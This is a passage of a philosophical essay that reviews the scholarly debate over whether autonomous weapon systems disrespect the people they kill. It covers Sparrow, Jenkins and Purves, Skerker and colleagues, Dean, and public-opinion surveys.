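Philosophers often say that certain weapons are evil in themselves because nobody can use them in keeping with the principles of distinction and proportionality. Sparrow objects that this explanation usually ignores the context of use, since mines in a fenced field need not be indiscriminate. He also objects that calling a weapon evil in itself because it can't avoid hitting civilians adds nothing, since the principle of distinction already forbids it.

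Sparrow finds it more persuasive to say that evil weapons cause disproportionate suffering, but he thinks this explanation also fails, given what accepted weapons do to people. In "Robots and Respect", he wrote that the rules of war allow means that leave people "dying of burns or mangled and bleeding to death in the mud".

According to Skerker and colleagues, Sparrow says it is a mistake to look only at the civilians whom AWS would spare. He thinks some weapons, including AWS, are evil in themselves because they fail to acknowledge the humanity of the people they target and increase the horror of war. Respect isn't redundant in the way distinction was, because it can forbid a way of killing people whom distinction allows us to kill.

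The problem about context is harder to avoid. An army could send an AWS to destroy an uncrewed drone or an empty radar station. Nobody would die, so there would be nobody to disrespect. By the standard Sparrow applies to mines, AWS are not evil in themselves, because an army can use them innocently in some contexts. He could answer that killing people with AWS is evil in itself, even if the weapons are not, and keep his verdict on the airfield. But he would need a further reason for banning the weapons altogether, such as the difficulty of making sure that states used them only against machines.

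### A moral tragedy

Sparrow doesn't think the prohibition on evil weapons is absolute. In a note to the rejoinder, he concedes that only "the most hardline of deontologists" would refuse to do certain things no matter how many lives were at stake. (A deontologist thinks that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.) But he says that anyone willing to use any weapon whenever it would do some good doesn't really believe in the category of evil weapons. He suggests it would be more precise to say that using an evil weapon is "a moral tragedy" even when fewer people die as a result.

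This is softer than his position in the interview published a few weeks earlier, where he described the category, in its strongest formulation, as weapons that it would never be ethical to use. It is also hard to apply. A tragic act might be wrong, or it might be right despite a terrible moral loss. If the commander may send the AWS as long as she recognises that loss, Sparrow has conceded most of what Jenkins and Purves wanted. If she may not, we need to know how many lives would change the answer. Presumably six is too few, or the category would rule out very little. Saving 9,000, as in the 2015 example, might be enough. The two sides would then nearly agree, since Jenkins and Purves also thought at the time that there was a moral objection for those lives to override.

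Heller takes Sparrow to be flexible too, but on weaker evidence than the note about tragedy. Heller counts him among the "more pragmatic deontologists", quoting his remark that if AWS would kill fewer noncombatants than human troops, there is "a strong consequentialist case" for deploying them, "regardless of other ethical concerns". In the 2025 article, Heller implies that Sparrow would change his mind if AWS complied with the law better than soldiers. But Sparrow made the remark while setting out Arkin's argument, which he went on to criticise for relying on consequentialism. He can think the consequentialist case is strong and still think other considerations outweigh it.

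### Counting more than one battle

So far the example includes only the deaths at the airfield. Sparrow also worries that robots make war more likely, and another note to the rejoinder cites his earlier work on arms control and the future of war. In the original article, he adds that states are likely to use robots more aggressively even in peacetime, because no pilot's life is at risk. To use invented numbers again, if armies with AWS killed four civilians per battle instead of ten, but fought three battles instead of one, they would kill twelve civilians instead of ten.

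Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to AWS and thinks critics have understated it. Civilian casualties also make states less willing to use force, so a weapon that spares civilians may make them even more willing to go to war. This is a problem for anyone who defends AWS on the grounds that they spare civilians, because weapons that perform better in each battle may also lead to more battles.

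It is a reason for states not to acquire AWS, but Jenkins and Purves were discussing what to do in a given situation. A commander who already has the weapons and is already at war probably won't prevent the next war by letting six more people die at an airfield. A ban also doesn't guarantee that nobody will have the weapons. Sparrow himself sees "a real danger" that states will develop and deploy them anyway.

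A later critic of AWS, in a piece from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, questions whether the choice is between robots and soldiers as they fight now. The critic argues that most unlawful deaths result from military strategy rather than rogue combatants, so armies could save many lives by changing their strategy. The commander, for example, might reduce the deaths from ten to four by warning the workers and waiting a day. If she can do that, she should, and she doesn't need the AWS. Jenkins and Purves's argument matters when she has already taken every such step and the AWS would still kill fewer people.

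### Does the rejoinder answer the charge?

One way to test the charge is to replace the AWS with another weapon. Suppose the enemy soldiers are in bunkers, and the commander could take the airfield with poison gas, killing four civilians. If sparing civilians were enough to make using a weapon compatible with respect, then using the gas would be compatible with respect, and hardly anyone thinks it is. Sparrow is therefore right that the number of civilians spared doesn't determine whether using a weapon is compatible with respect. Jenkins and Purves's argument works only if AWS are not like gas.

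Skerker and colleagues give a reason to think they aren't. Gas, napalm and starvation are cruel because they cause gratuitous suffering to the people they are used on, and AWS need not cause it. Sparrow had denied that suffering explains the category, and his view has some merit. Anyone who thinks an army shouldn't use even a gas that killed instantly and painlessly must think that something besides cruelty can make a weapon evil.

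But even if some other feature can make it wrong to use a weapon that would spare civilians, Sparrow has to show that AWS have that feature. If AWS are evil in themselves, sparing six civilians wouldn't make it right to use them, but that doesn't show that they are evil. To show this, he goes back to the robot's agency and the survey of public feeling, judging by Skerker and colleagues' account of the rejoinder. Jenkins and Purves's first charge was that nothing of this kind separates AWS from accepted weapons. Unless Sparrow can answer that charge, he is asking the commander to let six more workers die to avoid an insult that he hasn't shown to exist.

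## Where was the dispute left after 2016?

The exchange ended in the fall of 2016 with neither side persuaded. Jenkins and Purves held that using AWS shows enemy soldiers the same respect as using accepted weapons. Sparrow still defended the category of *mala in se* and, as Skerker and colleagues report, still put AWS in it.

Jenkins and Purves were themselves critics of AWS, not advocates. They had published their own case against the weapons a year before the exchange, and they published another in 2020, in the same paper that answers Sparrow's rejoinder.

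### Killing for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claimed that "a pair of compelling objections" supports the public's aversion to AWS. They wanted objections that better engineering could never remove and that would not also count against driverless cars.

Their first objection is that nobody can write moral judgment down as a set of rules. They borrow from the philosopher John McDowell, who argued that however subtle the code, applying it mechanically would strike us as wrong in some cases. They conclude that a machine can never exercise moral judgment, since it can only follow its code. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a commentary on the paper, replies that a programmer could have a machine infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases. This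 reply looks even stronger now, and it is a particular problem for their objection in this exchange because Sparrow's clearest case of an AWS is a machine that learns.

The second objection is meant to hold even if the machine's decisions are excellent. Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake a soldier can make. He can get the facts wrong, for example by taking a camera for a gun, know the facts but misjudge what is morally permitted, or judge correctly but fire a moment too late. They expected AWS to make far fewer mistakes of fact and execution than people do, which could more than make up for a lack of moral judgment. An example in Philosophical Disquisitions compares a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20% of the time with an AWS that has no moral judgment but picks the wrong target 5% of the time. It is hard to prefer the soldier merely because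 his moral judgment is sound.

Purves and colleagues answer that just war theory is concerned with why people kill as well as whom they kill. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever decides to kill someone in war should do it for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.
3. An AWS has no such states.
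4. So an AWS never kills for the right reasons, even when it picks the right target.
5. This is a serious moral reason not to use one.

They support premise 1 by citing the traditional requirement that a state go to war with the right intention, and Augustine's concern with the motives of individual soldiers. They add that we would be uneasy about sending a sociopath to war even if he followed every rule, or a racist who killed only legitimate targets but did it out of hatred. They think an AWS is like the sociopath because moral reasons do not motivate it. Premise 5 is deliberately modest, since it allows that the objection could be outweighed if AWS made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

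Unlike the features that Jenkins and Purves dismissed in 2016, this feature would distinguish AWS from cruise missiles, since a missile doesn't decide whom to kill. Purves and colleagues accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine, because only the first kind chooses its victims. They add that the first kind might still be better overall.

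But this seems to create a problem for the 2016 reply. If the clever mine chooses its victims, so does an AWS, and Sparrow has the distinction he was looking for. If the officer chooses them, she can do so for the right reasons, and the 2015 objection fails. Jenkins and Purves could say that in 2016 they were asking only whether AWS differ in respect, which is separate from the question of reasons. Still, their 2015 objection and the stronger half of Sparrow's argument both depend on the machine taking the decision away from the officer.

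The obvious criticism is that a machine unable to act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) argues that it is better to send weapons that can't act for the wrong reason than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Jenkins and Purves had by then conceded much of this, writing with Skerker that if most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives should make us welcome the robots.

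### The answer to the rejoinder

In that 2020 paper, Skerker and colleagues call Sparrow's support for his view of evil weapons "unconvincing", but they try to rescue part of the view. They agree that it is a moral problem if a machine can't acknowledge the humanity of the people it kills, but they think he hasn't explained why.

Skerker and colleagues start their explanation with what permits soldiers to kill each other. Normally everybody has a right not to be attacked. They model soldiers on each side as giving up part of that right to soldiers on the other, so that each side may attack the other within the rules. They call this the martial contract. Volunteers accept its terms implicitly by taking on the role. (Conscripts are set aside as needing a more complex argument.) On this account, a soldier killed within the rules has not been wronged.

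On their view, you can give up a right of this kind only to someone who can bear duties in return. Such a person has to recognise moral rules as moral, rather than as rules like those for sailing a small boat, and appreciate what a life is worth to the person living it. They think we learn this from our own projects and our knowledge that we will die. An AWS has neither, so no soldier can have given it permission to attack him.

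The officer also cannot transfer her own permission to the machine. A client who lets her accountant see her financial papers has not allowed him to send them to another firm. So a soldier wounded by an AWS can reasonably resent the officer who launched it, though he could not reasonably resent an enemy soldier who shot him. Skerker and colleagues conclude that "All AWS targets are illegitimate targets", however accurately the machine distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

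This also repairs the argument about reasons. The killer must now be capable of acting for moral reasons, but he need not act for them when he kills. An ordinary soldier with bad motives still qualifies, but a child or a trained dog doesn't.

The weak point is the comparison with the accountant. He isn't allowed to send the papers to another firm, but he is surely allowed to run them through tax software. Sparrow and his critics originally disagreed about whether an AWS is more like the other firm or the software. Skerker and colleagues say that the "intermediate status" of an AWS's agency prevents the officer from counting as the one who targets its victims, but they need a reason to think this status exists.

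They consider roughly this dilemma. If a machine is sophisticated enough to follow the laws of war, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers could give up their rights to it. If it isn't that sophisticated, it is just a means by which the officer kills. They reply, using the three kinds of mistake from 2015, that a machine could follow the laws as well as soldiers do by seeing better and reacting faster, without understanding morality. That seems right, and it shows that a very capable machine need not be a moral agent. But it doesn't show that the machine is more than a tool, since engineers also improve missiles by giving them better sensors and faster reactions.

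The two sides were closer in 2020 than in 2016. Both now thought that killing with a sufficiently sophisticated AWS would disrespect the enemy. They still disagreed about simpler weapons, which Skerker and colleagues treat as tools and Sparrow condemns by appealing to convention. Sparrow also wants a ban, while Skerker and colleagues take no position on whether the disrespect outweighs the lives AWS might save.

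Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, rejects both the argument from respect and the argument from reasons. He imagines nations that fight their wars entirely with robots, in a zone without civilians, and agree in advance to accept the result, as if each had sent a champion to a duel. He thinks such a war must be permissible because nobody dies, but says both arguments would forbid it. This seems mistaken, because Sparrow objects to how AWS kill people, and Purves and colleagues object to machines deciding to kill people without the right reasons, but no people are killed in this war. The example does count against calling the weapon itself evil, as the attack on an empty radar station did.

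### How much should public attitudes count?

For weapons that are only tools, Sparrow's case depends on the shared understanding that killing by robot is disrespectful. Jenkins and Purves had denied that public opinion could settle the matter. Dean (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, takes a position between them. He grants, for the sake of argument, that revulsion at these weapons is widespread, and concludes that it gives us a real but fairly weak reason not to use them.

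Dean first considers a case that favours Jenkins and Purves. A nation at war asks its enemy to send only soldiers of northern European descent, because its traditions hold that only people of its own race are worthy opponents. The request deserves no weight, since it rests on a racist ideal. But a second case shows that a convention can matter without a sound moral argument behind it. Here the nation asks that nobody shoot at its soldiers with ammunition containing copper, which it believes contaminates the soul. If copper-free ammunition worked just as well, the enemy would have some reason to use it, even though the belief may be superstition.

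Dean distinguishes symbolic respect, which we show by following conventions, from the deeper respect for persons that gives conventions their point. Saving lives also expresses this deeper respect, which he thinks will often outweigh the symbolic kind. For example, if a society thinks it disrespectful to touch a stranger with the left hand, you have a reason not to do so, but you should still use both hands to drag a stranger out of a burning car. Similarly, on Dean's view, the commander at the airfield would have a reason not to send the AWS, but probably a stronger reason to send them.

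The copper case is a good answer to Jenkins and Purves. Dean is less convincing on how weak the reason is. He presents Sparrow as concerned with disrespect to the people who feel the revulsion, but Sparrow objects on behalf of the soldiers the robots kill. Ignoring an onlooker's feelings is usually a smaller wrong than insulting a man as you kill him. Some conventions are also much harder to outweigh than others. If a commander could save lives by mutilating a garrison's dead to frighten it into surrendering, few people would think the duty to respect the dead gave way as easily as the rule about left hands. Sparrow needs the convention against killing by robot to be of this stronger kind. Dean gives no particular reason to think it isn't, but Sparrow hasn't shown that it is.

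Many campaigners speak of human dignity rather than convention. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey assessed their arguments in 2018 and found several senses in which AWS could be said to violate dignity, but she concluded that other weapons do so too. Jenkins and Purves had raised much the same difficulty about respect. Sharkey recommended that opponents of AWS not rely on dignity alone.

### Has the revulsion faded?

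Sparrow had conceded in a note that his argument would "eventually lapse" if people got used to robots killing, and we can check whether they have.

The polling firm Ipsos ran an international survey for Human Rights Watch between November 2020 and January 2021. Dean reports that 41.9% of respondents strongly opposed the use of AWS and 19.4% somewhat opposed it, about 61% in all. Carpenter had found 55% opposed in 2013 but surveyed only Americans, so the two figures don't show that opposition grew. They also give no sign that it had faded.

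The later survey also gave opponents a list of reasons, and 66.2% of them, or about 40% of everyone surveyed, chose "They'd cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". Dean calls this weak evidence of widespread revulsion, and notes that it is somewhat circular to say that a weapon is wrong because it crosses a moral line. Like some commenters in Carpenter's survey, those who choose this answer are probably thinking of the machine as the killer, not as an officer's tool.

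Neither survey can settle whether people get used to robots killing, because the respondents had seen so little of it. Ipsos finished its survey before newspapers reported in 2021 that a drone might have attacked fighters on its own.

In August 2026, the *New York Times* reported that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three civilians in Ukraine that summer. Sparrow discussed the report the next month in a Jacobin interview, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). He said the drone was designed to home in on gas, and that somebody had fired it towards a particular service station, where it would recognise the propane tanks and try to crash into them. Because a person had chosen both the station and the kind of target, he wasn't sure the drone was fully autonomous.

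Sparrow didn't think the capability was new either. The Israeli Harpy already circled until someone switched on an air defence radar, and then crashed into it. An American anti-ship missile can pick out the most valuable ship in a group and, if another missile has already destroyed that ship, attack the next one. Sparrow thought the new developments were that Russia had used such a drone, that it ran on a widely available Nvidia chip, and that it had reportedly killed civilians.

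So the strike is not a good test of his argument. His 2016 definition of an AWS requires some uncertainty about what it will attack, and a drone looking for propane tanks may leave very little uncertainty. People could also be outraged by the deaths simply because the victims were civilians, whether a person or a machine chose the target.

In the interview, Sparrow still places weapons on a scale. At one end is a modern anti-tank mine, which can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle and may count the vehicles passing over it so that it explodes when the whole column is inside the minefield. He says it is "hard to get too worried about that". At the other end is the Terminator, or something like Anthropic's Claude choosing targets, where he thinks it is easier to see that something is wrong.

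In 2016, Sparrow said that people are perhaps especially uneasy about landmines, though he was thinking mainly of anti-personnel mines. Anti-tank mines also kill people, selecting them by sensor while nobody is watching. If this doesn't trouble us, the convention he appeals to can't condemn every machine that selects and kills human beings, and may condemn only those that seem to make a choice. That would be a problem for the part of his argument about tools, which was supposed to work even for weapons with no agency.

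Sparrow also returned to the subject in the journal where the exchange began, with *Robots and Respect Revisited: From Autonomous Weapon Systems to Autonomous Military Operations*. Ethics & International Affairs (2026) commissioned essays for its fortieth volume from scholars who had written some of its most cited articles, asking them to use their earlier work as a "launching pad" and explain how the landscape had changed.

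When Sparrow spoke to Jacobin, states had not adopted the ban he wanted. He said that unless people "band together to stop it", armies will hand more and more decisions about targets to machines. On his own account, this could eventually make some of those killings less wrong, because people would stop regarding them as disrespectful. An army could then help make its robots acceptable by using them until people got used to them. Sparrow can reply that the early killings would still have been wrong, just as a gesture that no longer offends anyone was still an insult when it did. His other argument, that nobody decides whether the victim lives or dies, would still apply because it doesn't depend on what people are used to.
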